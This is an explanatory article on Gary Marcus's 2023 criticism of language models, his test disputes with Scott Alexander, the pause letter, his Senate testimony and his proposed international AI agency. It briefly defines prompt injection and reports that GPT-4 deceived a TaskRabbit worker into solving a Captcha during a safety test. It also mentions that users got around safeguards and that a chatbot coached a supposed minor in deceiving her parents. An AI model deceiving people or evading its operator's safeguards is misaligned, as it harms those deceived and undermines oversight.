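# Gary Marcus on Twitter in 2023: criticism of language models, calls for regulation, and disputes

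## Who Gary Marcus was, and who was arguing about AI on Twitter

Gary Marcus (born 1970) is an American cognitive scientist and an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. In 2023 he was among the most visible critics of artificial intelligence on Twitter, which Elon Musk renamed X that July. Marcus argued that the new chatbots were unreliable and far from human intelligence, and that governments should regulate them for that reason. In March he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest training runs, and in May he testified in the US Senate. His views put him at odds with the companies building the systems, people who thought AI would soon kill everyone, and people who wanted hardly any regulation.

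The systems at issue were large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-4 is one, and the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on such models. LLMs produce likely text, which can be false. Researchers call a fluent but false or made-up statement a hallucination. *This is the teenage phase of AI* (2023), a long interview with Marcus in the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, retold a well-known case. A colleague of the American law professor Jonathan Turley asked ChatGPT about law professors accused of sexual harassment. The answer included Turley, described an incident on a student trip to Alaska that never took place, and linked to a Washington Post article that did not exist.

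Companies improved their models mainly by scaling, which means adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), data and computing power without changing the basic design. OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. People define AGI differently, and some of the quarrels of 2023 were essentially about those differences.

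Marcus came to AI from the study of how children learn grammar. He took his doctorate at MIT under Steven Pinker, the psychologist of language, and worked on why small children say "goed" and "breaked". In 1992 he, Pinker and colleagues proposed that a child has two mechanisms for forming the past tense, a rule ("add -ed") and a memory for irregular verbs that works much like a neural network. He set out the general theory in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), and his later proposals for AI also combine rules with neural networks. Uber bought his machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, in December 2016, and he ran the AI laboratory that Uber built on it until the following March. In 2019 he co-founded a robotics company, Robust.AI, and published *Rebooting AI* with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University.

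### A rule that works for any number

A small example illustrates Marcus's technical argument. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives four training pairs, each a binary number matched with itself: 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. People who see these pairs and are then given 1111 answer 1111. In the 1990s Marcus gave the same kind of problem to a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network with an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer. It copied new numbers such as 1100 correctly, but for 1111 it typically gave 1110.

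The training numbers were all even, so in binary they all ended in 0. Each output unit learns from its own errors, and answering 0 had never been an error for the rightmost unit. The network had learned to copy the other digits, but this did not carry over to the last one.

A programmer would solve the problem by writing f(x) = x. Here x is a variable and 1111 is one instance of it. The program binds the instance to the variable, applies the operation (here, copying) and returns 1111, even if no one has tried that number before. Marcus calls this use of variables, instances, bindings and operations symbol manipulation. Ordinary software, from spreadsheets to web browsers, depends on it.

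He thinks people depend on it too. In *Relations between Variables* (2003 printing), a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, his evidence includes the ease with which English speakers add "-ing" to a verb they have never met, even an odd one like "outgorbachev". He also points to *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), in which he, Vijayan and colleagues played infants two minutes of made-up sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga", then tested them on entirely new syllables. Fifteen of 16 infants attended longer to sentences that broke the pattern. This is good evidence that infants generalize beyond the sounds they have heard, but the claim that they do so by manipulating symbols is Marcus's interpretation.

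The argument in the book is narrower than the version that circulated on Twitter. Marcus rejects the claim that neural networks cannot represent rules. A network that takes in a whole number through one input unit, with a connection weight of 1, computes f(x) = x for every value. A network that spreads the number over several units can also represent the rule, but it will not necessarily learn it from examples. The dispute is therefore about what networks learn from training, and a perceptron from the 1990s cannot settle that for LLMs, which have a different design and vastly more data. Marcus believes LLMs still have this weakness. In an interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, he said that LLMs are extremely good at approximating how people use language, but that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". He cited work by six Apple researchers who found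 that models break down far from their training data.

His remedy was always to keep neural networks and combine them with explicit rules, knowledge or reasoning tools in hybrid systems, also called neurosymbolic systems. One of his favorite examples is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, in which neural networks evaluate positions while a conventional search procedure works through possible moves. In 2020 he made the much bolder claim that AI systems that did not reason over detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", OpenAI's 2019 model.

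Hybrid systems have since become common. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes symbolic methods as already central to the most advanced models. LLMs now use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers while they work, and developers use the same tools to supervise training. This supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful. It gives less support to his view that AI should be built around explicit knowledge and models of the world, because in these systems a large trained network still proposes what to try and the symbolic tool often checks the result.

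### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus made his case to a general audience in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the science magazine Nautilus on March 10, 2022. Deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, trains neural networks with many layers. Marcus described it as a way of recognizing patterns that worked best when errors mattered little. It hardly mattered if his phone missed a few pictures when he searched for an old photograph of a rabbit, but it mattered a great deal if a car failed to recognize a person holding a stop sign in the road. He and Davis had also given GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, a story about someone who absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In the continuation GPT-3 generated, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

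He then turned to scaling. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found in 2020 that language models improved in a regular way as they grew, a pattern they called scaling laws. Marcus objected that the models were improving at predicting words, which he did not accept as a measure of comprehension. He also argued that the laws were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He pointed to work at DeepMind and Google in which bigger models became more fluent without becoming more trustworthy. The field, he wrote, might "already be running into scaling limits". He used words like "may" and "perhaps" throughout the essay, but not in its title.

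In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus recalled that hundreds of people on Twitter loved the essay and thousands hated it, and that few seemed to have read past the headline. The numbers are his own impression, but well-known people did ridicule the essay. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mocked the essay that month with an image in the style of its artwork. Greg Brockman, then the company's chief technology officer, had DALL-E 2 illustrate the title, and the program garbled the words. Marcus recounted these episodes with some relish in a November 2023 post, *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, and called a meme by the AI researcher Joscha Bach the funniest. Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Meta and a former friend of Marcus,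 joined in the ridicule on Facebook.

GPT-4 came out a year after the essay and was a large advance on GPT-3, as one of Marcus's readers objected. The title was soon proved wrong if read as a forecast that progress would stop. Marcus replied in 2024 that he had been writing about obstacles to general intelligence, and that he would now soften the title slightly.

### From a tweet to the newspapers

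OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within about three months it had 100 million users. Until then Marcus had mostly been arguing with specialists. Now anyone with a browser could see language models make things up, and editors wanted somebody to explain it. In Scientific American he warned that such systems could create an "avalanche of misinformation". By May 2023 Calcalist described him as one of the most sought-after interviewees on the subject.

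Marcus's criticism often started as a short post with an example attached. In April 2022 he commented on ten DALL-E 2 images that were supposed to show a red cube and a blue cube in a particular arrangement, and noted that none matched the full description. "Compositionality *is* the wall," he tweeted, referring to the ability to understand a whole from its parts and how they fit together. A follow-up tweet, preserved in the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, had 54 likes and 7 retweets when a blogger copied it into a post. Those figures predate ChatGPT and don't indicate how large his audience was a year later, but they show that a post could spread without being popular if someone with readers picked it up. Posts like these can show that a failure happens, but not how often.

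He published the longer versions in his Substack newsletter, which he had started in 2022. Its *Sitemap* for 2023 lists 70 titles, more than one a week. They cover Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February and misinformation and the pause letter in spring, with a burst of posts in November when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Many are retorts to that week's news, such as "Nope, the Turing Test has not been solved".

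In 2022 Musk tweeted that AGI would exist by 2029. Marcus wrote a short essay disagreeing, then offered to bet Musk $100,000 at even stakes. He and Davis proposed five tests, including understanding a film and writing 10,000 lines of good original code, and Musk would win if AI passed any three by 2029. Within a day, somebody raised the stake to $500,000. Musk never answered, but the press was still covering the offer a year later.

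Journalists also treated Marcus as a forecaster. Calcalist credited him with a tweet from early 2023 predicting that the term "prompt injection attack" would appear in headlines outside the technology pages that year. Such an attack inserts instructions into text that a model reads, so that the model disobeys its operator. The newspaper considered the prediction fulfilled by coverage in the Washington Post and The Register, although The Register is a technology site. His largest documented audience was for *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), a talk he gave at the TED conference that April, which has drawn more than 1.5 million views on TED's website.

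### The camps of 2023

The people Marcus argued with fell into loose groups, and some of the labels for them were insults. Heads of AI laboratories, especially Altman, expected far more capable systems soon and meant to build them. By Marcus's account, Altman wrote that "AGI is going to be wild" within an hour of DALL-E 2's release. Marcus shared their hopes for AI but not their timetable. He told Calcalist that AI might help develop drugs, look after old people and deal with climate change. By early 2023 LeCun was voicing doubts like Marcus's about the limits of LLMs, and Marcus took a talk Altman gave in Cambridge that November as a sign that Altman had come to agree with him. Marcus posted about it triumphantly, then conceded in a reply to his own post that Altman was "not really full Gary Marcus".

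"Doomers" was the usual, often hostile, name for people who thought AI would probably cause human extinction. They and their critics exchanged estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of the doomers, argued in Time magazine that continued AI development would kill everyone. Marcus told Calcalist that he put the risk below 1 percent and that Yudkowsky thought AGI was much closer than it was. But he objected to the mockery of Yudkowsky because he agreed with him that nobody had a plan for controlling such a system. Marcus also said on the podcast The Good Fight that superior AI might eventually pose a serious threat to humanity.

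Accelerationists, who often put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, wanted AI developed as fast as possible and opposed most regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for this view in October 2023. In a tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), Marcus replied, "I am a techno-optimist, too," but added that long-term optimism was no reason to ignore risks. He disagreed with accelerationists on regulation, and had already called Silicon Valley's resistance to any rules "stupid".

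Marcus's factual views were closest to those of the AI ethics researchers, who studied harms already under way, such as bias and misinformation. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their colleagues had described LLMs as "stochastic parrots", systems that repeat a great deal with little understanding, and Marcus quoted the phrase with approval in his 2022 essay. His main fear in 2023 was for democracy. He told Calcalist that Russia had spent about $1 million a month on disinformation around the 2016 American election, and that AI would cut the cost of such work to almost nothing. He wanted research money spent on both short-term and long-term risks, with much more going to the short-term ones. The ethicists and the people worried about extinction attacked each other for much of the year, and Marcus thought this gave Congress an excuse to do nothing.

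## His case that language models were unreliable, and how it has held up

Marcus argues that language models are unreliable because of how they learn. An LLM learns by predicting text, so it picks up which words tend to follow which. Marcus thinks nothing in this process gives it an explicit model of the world, meaning a record of what exists, where it is and what happens to it. The LLM is right when the usual word patterns lead to the right answer, and wrong when they don't. Users cannot easily tell the difference, because the wrong answers are just as fluent. A bigger LLM trained on more text gets more questions right, but on this account it still lacks a model of the world, so it will get others wrong.

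In January 2020 Marcus gave GPT-2 the start of a story in which someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home. GPT-2 placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". It also added one trophy to two trophies and got five. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 was not following what it was given, since someone following the story would keep track of the keys.

The errors don't establish that conclusion. A network might need some model of the world to predict text well, and it would still make mistakes if that model were poor. It is therefore hard to tell from failed prompts whether a network has a poor model or none.

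### 157 tests of GPT-3

Marcus and Davis repeated the exercise with GPT-3 in August 2020, in an article for MIT Technology Review. They also published the full set of tests behind the article. They had used about 80 different prompts and run almost all of them at two settings. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) report 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers across the 157 tests.

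This was better evidence than the single failures Marcus posted on Twitter, because it included the successes. But he and Davis had written the prompts to probe for weaknesses and graded the answers themselves, so the 45 percent failure rate does not measure how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use. They sometimes graded severely. In a later round, they failed an answer about how to eat soup without a spoon because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork, though they noted that the rest of the answer was fine.

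Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought these lists of failures followed a pattern. A company releases a model, somebody ("usually Gary Marcus") shows that it fails at trivial tasks, and a bigger model then does those tasks without trouble. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander gave an improved version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He counted between five and seven correct answers, depending on how strictly they were graded. Of six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the improved version got four right, and he gave it half credit for a fifth. He also tried similar prompts, to check that OpenAI had not just added Marcus's examples by hand. Alexander argued that Marcus's examples could not show that GPT-3 lacked some special ingredient, since the next model kept getting them right, but he did not claim that it had human intelligence.

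Davis and Marcus replied that Alexander had retested only the failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. This is a good objection, because GPT-3's answers varied from run to run and some failures would have become successes on a second try even if the model had not changed. Davis and Marcus reran 80 examples on the newer version and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45 to 50 percent, which could easily be chance in a set this small. GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020 when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three more join, but in 2022 it answered five. However, Davis and Marcus also found that the bizarre answers had mostly gone and the remaining errors were subtler, progress that a strict count of passes and failures missed.

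Marcus and Alexander then argued about what the failures meant. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but saw no reason to think that newer models had gained "cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that he and Davis could find lots of reasoning failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander turned the bet down because he expected them to succeed.

Alexander thought that people also build their models of the world out of pattern-matching. In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, he described putting Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right against GPT-3's 63 percent. One child is weak evidence, but nobody would conclude from those mistakes that the child lacked a part of the brain. He was close to 50-50 on his theory that more scale would produce better reasoning in the same way. He gave a 66 percent chance that some language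 model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems before 2030.

### GPT-4 and the word "third"

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and one of Alexander's readers soon gave it the 15 prompts from *My Bet*. It answered all of them correctly, including the nine that GPT-2 had failed and the six that the first GPT-3 had failed. The reader told it to keep its answers short but gave it no other help.

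Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole result, although the prompts were famous by then and GPT-4's training data probably included them. Marcus himself had warned against testing models on well-known examples word for word. Someone then reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well, though this was a small test. Another person pointed out that the web pages containing the prompts mostly showed GPT-3's wrong answers, so memorizing them would not have helped much.

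Marcus soon tweeted that GPT-4 was undoubtedly better than GPT-3, but that he could not imagine making a system safe if it "cannot understand the word 'third' even with billions of training examples". In one trial, a user asked GPT-4 for the third letter of the third word in the question itself, which began "What is the third letter". The third word is "the", so the answer is "e", but GPT-4 treated "third" as the third word and answered "i". The user did not notice the mistake until someone else pointed it out.

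Others blamed tokenization. Before text reaches a language model, a program cuts it into tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The model therefore does not receive the individual letters inside a token and must learn spelling indirectly. GPT-4 could find the third item in a list and the third digit of the third three-digit prime number, which suggests that it could handle the word "third".

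Tokenization explains mistakes about letters better than mistakes about words, because spaces mark where words begin and end. One commenter guessed that ordinary text rarely refers to words by their position, so the model had little chance to learn the skill. Either way, Marcus's diagnosis was probably wrong. But his practical complaint still holds, because a user who saw GPT-4 handle prime numbers would hardly expect it to get the third word of a sentence wrong.

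### Seven predictions about GPT-4

On December 25, 2022, before GPT-4 came out, Marcus guaranteed in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* that "minds will be blown" and then made what he called seven dark predictions.

1. GPT-4 would be hard to control and make a significant number of stupid errors that nobody could fully predict. This came true, as the trouble with "third" shows. But Marcus did not say how many errors would be significant, so the prediction could hardly have failed.

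2. It would solve many of the specific items in earlier tests, yet still reason unreliably, particularly in longer and more complex scenarios. This was a good forecast. GPT-4 passed the old prompts and then tripped over a question with two steps. The part about medicine was much safer, since he allowed for GPT-4 either refusing to answer or occasionally giving dangerous advice.

3. Hallucinations would remain common and easy to induce, its safeguards would be too weak or too strict, and bad actors would eventually replicate much of it. Hallucinations did persist, and users quickly found ways around the safeguards. By 2024 anyone could download a model of roughly GPT-4's ability.

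4. Programmers would not be able to connect its output reliably to a database or a virtual assistant. This was his worst prediction. In June 2023 OpenAI gave GPT-4 a way to return structured requests that ordinary software could run, and developers built a great many products on it. He had said "reliably", and the results were not always predictable, so he might claim half a point.

5. GPT-4 by itself would not be AGI. It would not drive a car reliably, or make a robot as versatile as Rosie, the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*. This was true but very safe, and OpenAI did not claim otherwise.

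6. Alignment, the problem of getting machines to do what people want, would remain unsolved. This was true of GPT-4 and is still true in 2026. It is mainly a statement about the whole field, though he added that people would find hidden bias in GPT-4 within days or months.

7. Scaling would help only up to a point, and trustworthy general AI would come from more structured systems with built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning. He expected the field to shift its focus within a decade. This concerns AI in general, and nobody can score it fully yet. So far developers have adopted the tools but not the built-in knowledge.

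Marcus correctly expected GPT-4 to be a large advance that would still make things up. But this does little to support his view of scaling, because Alexander also expected GPT-4 to fail plenty of tests, which is why he refused the bet. Only later models could provide evidence for one view over the other, and even they are an imperfect test, because companies have changed more than the size of their models since 2023. They now train models to work through a problem at length before answering, and connect them to search engines and other programs.

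After GPT-4's release, Marcus wrote that he was more convinced by LeCun's description of it as an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. He also feared the harm unreliable systems would do once they were widely used, which he called MAI risk, for "mediocre AI".

In March 2026, davegoldblatt published a much larger tally, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. It evaluated 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's Substack posts between 2022 and 2026 and concluded that he was more right than wrong. But language models did the scoring, which makes the result awkward evidence in a dispute about whether to trust them. A simple count also gives a safe claim, such as that GPT-4 would hallucinate, the same weight as a bold one about the limits of scaling.

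### Do models still make things up?

Language models do hallucinate, although the rate varies greatly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 50 percent, even though it gave wrong answers to only 20 percent of all the questions.

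In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Two of Google's models had far lower rates, with 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

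Marcus can fairly cite the high figures. Nearly four years after his predictions, one of the best models in the world guesses more often than not when it does not have the right answer. The low figures fit his case less well. All four models are large language models, so the spread suggests that the rate of guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its model and is not set by text prediction itself. A low rate alone does not show that a model is useful, since a model that declined every question would score zero.

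Marcus has conceded a little on this. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) allowed in November that there was "an argument that things are improving", but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. He could be right about the investment even if the models become quite reliable.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A result from a week later is much harder to reconcile with his picture of LLMs. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis puts the tightest possible limit on how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from what mathematicians expect.

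On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published no paper, only about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from definitions and earlier results. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the checks covered whether the formal statement matched the hypothesis, whether the code compiled and proved that statement, and whether it relied on a bug in Lean.

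Two days after the announcement, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that people were misreading it. AI had not done it alone, because a brilliant mathematician had guided Claude for months. The work had also depended on Lean, a symbolic system, and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that people had built over years, and medicine and business have nothing like Mathlib. Marcus compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov at chess, a feat of brute force that did not generalize to much else. He also said the proof was 250,000 pages long, was "hardly elegant", and had so far yielded no new techniques that he had heard of.

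Some of this criticism already holds up poorly after a fortnight. Alpöge explained on November 24 that the page count was a joke, according to *Claude攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. Both came out after Marcus wrote. He also helped spread a mistaken challenge to the proof, as the journalist Jesse Singal (2026) reported.

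Marcus's point about human guidance is sound, but he overstated it. In an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge described steering the work toward a promising combination of ideas, one of which was already new. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credited Claude with a suggestion central to the argument, about how many times to repeat a certain construction, and expected it to astonish other mathematicians. OpenAI had also released hundreds of mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, so months of expert steering are not always necessary.

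The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose language model that people also use to write software and answer questions.

The proof supports Marcus's long-standing case for hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic tools, but it counts heavily against his view of what the language model can contribute. The symbolic tool, Lean, was indispensable. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that Lean is a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Without it, hardly anyone would have believed 17 million lines of machine-written mathematics. But Lean only checks proofs. Claude, the kind of system that Marcus said would lack abstract understanding, did much of the work of finding this one.

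His complaint about reliability still stands wherever answers can't be checked automatically. Lean could reject Claude's bad steps, however many there were, but no program can do the same for a medical diagnosis or a legal opinion. Marcus thinks this limits the achievement largely to mathematics. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods to work for anything one can definitely test, including building better AI. Software falls in between, because automatic tests catch many faults, but a program can pass them all and still not do what its owner wanted.

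## His campaign for regulation: the pause letter, the Senate hearing and an international agency

Marcus thought LLMs were unreliable and a long way from AGI, yet he spent much of 2023 campaigning for governments to restrain them, which some people found odd. In late March he amplified a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and people speculated in a Twitter thread about what Marcus now believed.

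In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus replied that he had not changed his mind. He argued that a machine does not have to be superintelligent to do serious damage, because risk depends mostly on power, which often comes down to access. A single idiot with the nuclear codes, he wrote, could destroy the world. His near-term worry was "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI, which he said grows as more people use unreliable software and as that software gets access to more of the world. The company Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate other programs. In a safety test, GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, a test meant to keep bots out, although a researcher was carrying out the model's browser commands. Marcus also cited a report by Europol, the EU's police agency, on how criminals could use LLMs for fraud, impersonation and propaganda.

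This removes the contradiction, but it puts two rather different dangers under one name. Chatbots give bad medical advice because they are unreliable, so they should do it less as models improve. But better models should also be more useful to criminals, because they would write more convincing phishing emails.

Marcus said he turned to policy in mid-February 2023, alarmed more by Microsoft's conduct than by any leap in the technology. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of his testimony that May, he had expected Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to hallucinate. But he had not expected Microsoft to keep it on the market after it advised a New York Times journalist to get a divorce, because companies had withdrawn earlier chatbots that misbehaved.

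### The pause letter

Later on the day of Marcus's MAI post, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Marcus signed it, though he had not helped draft it and had doubts about the wording. He asked what would count as more powerful than GPT-4 and how anyone would know, since OpenAI had published no details of that model's design or training data. He supported the spirit of the letter, which he took to be caution until people better understood the risks and benefits.

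Marcus's tweet promoting the pause letter passed 5 million views, more than any other he had written, and drew criticism from nearly every side. He reprinted the long tweet he wrote in reply in *The Open Letter Controversy*.

Emily Bender, the linguist, complained that the letter was dripping with hype. It included, for example, the question of whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace us, which made LLMs sound much more capable than she thought they were. Marcus did not think LLMs were close to AGI either, so he accepted that worries about hype were legitimate. But he denied that this weakened the case for reining in systems that companies were releasing so quickly, and pointed out that many signatories cared at least as much about short-term risks.

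Other critics distrusted the institute and Elon Musk, who had also signed. Marcus replied that people should judge the letter by its contents, and that most signatories had nothing to do with the institute. He thought the real news was that he had ended up on the same side as Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer he had debated heatedly in 2019. Marcus's reply was fair, but the suspicion of Musk was also reasonable, because Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month, and it released a rival chatbot in November.

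In the long tweet, Marcus did not answer people who asked what China would do during a pause. He gave an answer at the Senate hearing in May, after Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that the rest of the world would not wait. Marcus distinguished research, which America needed to keep pace with its rivals, from deployment on a massive scale. He suggested that a company could release a system to a million or 10 million people, but not to 100 million, and so find the problems sooner. This answer is sensible and fits MAI risk well, but it does little to defend the letter, which was about training and would have left GPT-4 and the Bing chatbot available to everyone.

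By then he had moved away from the letter's demands. In March he had scolded its critics, asking "Did anybody even read the letter?" In May he told Senator Josh Hawley that he had taken it "spiritually, not literally", and that he did not know whether a pause on GPT-4's successor was necessary. When Senator Cory Booker said that nobody was pausing, Marcus agreed. He explained that he had signed to draw attention to the problems and to the need for more work on trustworthy AI.

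As Booker had predicted, no major laboratory announced a pause. Altman told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months, but he rejected the idea of a pause of fixed length. By mid-November he had confirmed that the company was working on GPT-5. Google was already training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, in May.

### An international agency for AI

Marcus proposed his own plan in April, in his TED talk and in an essay for The Economist written with Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus later quoted their central demand, a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI". Governments, large technology companies, nonprofits, academics and society at large would guide and support it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google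 CEO call for global regulation of AI*, the agency would look for technical and political answers to problems such as misinformation, election interference and the design of new toxins.

The essay offered two models for an AI agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The IAEA can send inspectors into nuclear sites, whereas the aviation body advises states, which make and enforce their own laws. An AI agency built like the IAEA would therefore be far more powerful. Marcus acknowledged that he had worked out little of this. When Senator Dick Durbin asked how an international body could get authority over everyone, Marcus replied that this was "probably over my pay grade", as Hendrix recorded in *Transcript* (2023).

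His practical argument was that national laws were multiplying without coordination. In Fox News' *Do we need a UN for AI?* he said 37 countries had passed AI laws the year before, although the Economist essay had counted 37 regulations, not countries. He exaggerated when he warned the Senate that companies might have to train some 190 models, one for each country, using a huge amount of energy. Italy blocked ChatGPT over privacy at the end of March, and OpenAI got it restored within a month by changing its notices, user controls and age checks, without having to train a separate model for Italy.

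An early critique, Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, likened the idea to Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, except that Marcus and Reuel were serious. The libertarian think tank feared that an intrusive government could monitor how people used AI and punish unapproved uses. Marcus and Reuel had not proposed this, but they had left the agency's powers vague enough for people to imagine it.

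OpenAI's leaders also proposed an international agency that spring, an "IAEA for superintelligence", and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper predicted a less elegant patchwork of institutions instead, and so far that has been correct.

By July Marcus was launching something much smaller, the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI, with Reuel and Karen Bakker, a professor at the University of British Columbia. He announced it in *Jumpstarting AI Governance*. Omidyar Network was its first philanthropic backer. The center would offer "governance-in-a-box", a package of tools, training and advice for countries that lacked the expertise to regulate AI themselves. Marcus hoped philanthropists could move faster than governments and stay more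 independent of the technology companies. But the center had no authority over anyone and could only help countries that wanted help. Bakker died that August. The World Economic Forum's undated profile of Marcus lists him as the center's chief executive, but this doesn't show that the center is active.

Nobody has created the agency that Marcus and Reuel proposed. After the Seoul summit of May 2024, Chatham House noted that several countries had set up national AI safety institutes, but no single global institution existed to promote or research safer AI. That September an advisory body appointed by Guterres decided not to recommend an international agency for the time being. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is a forum for governments, but neither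 can inspect a laboratory or stop a model's release.

### The Senate hearing

On May 16 Marcus testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. His written testimony included a fake news story about aliens that GPT-4 had produced. He left the story out of his spoken statement but said these systems would create "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before". He also described a chatbot, available to millions of children, that had coached a supposed 13-year-old girl on deceiving her parents so she could go away with a 31-year-old man.

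Marcus asked for independent scientists to have access to new systems before companies released them widely, as part of a safety evaluation like a clinical trial. In the longer run, he wanted a global organization for AI safety, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund.

With Altman sitting beside him, Marcus told the senators that OpenAI had promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" but was now largely beholden to Microsoft. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, maintained that OpenAI was entirely independent, with a nonprofit in control, binding agreements that capped investors' profits, and no board seat for Microsoft. Marcus's remark has held up better, since in October 2025 OpenAI dropped the caps and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, in which Microsoft held about 27 percent,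 though the nonprofit kept control.

Marcus also pressed Altman on a question that Altman had sidestepped. Blumenthal had quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then answered that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but still did not mention extinction. Later in the hearing, Marcus said that Altman's sincerity was physically apparent to him from the next chair.

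Marcus said that AGI would have profound effects on labor when it came, and added "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He offered that figure for the sake of argument, not as a forecast. Moments earlier he had asked whether AI would take 10 years or 100 to replace more jobs than it created, and said that nobody knew. He did say plainly that AGI was not close.

### Three plans for regulation

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three specific rules. The table combines their answers with what they said elsewhere in the hearing.

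| | Marcus | Altman | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US agency | Yes, at cabinet level | Yes, to grant and revoke licenses | No, build on existing regulators |
| What the rules apply to | Systems released to very large numbers of people | Models above a threshold of capability or computing power | High-risk uses, such as elections |
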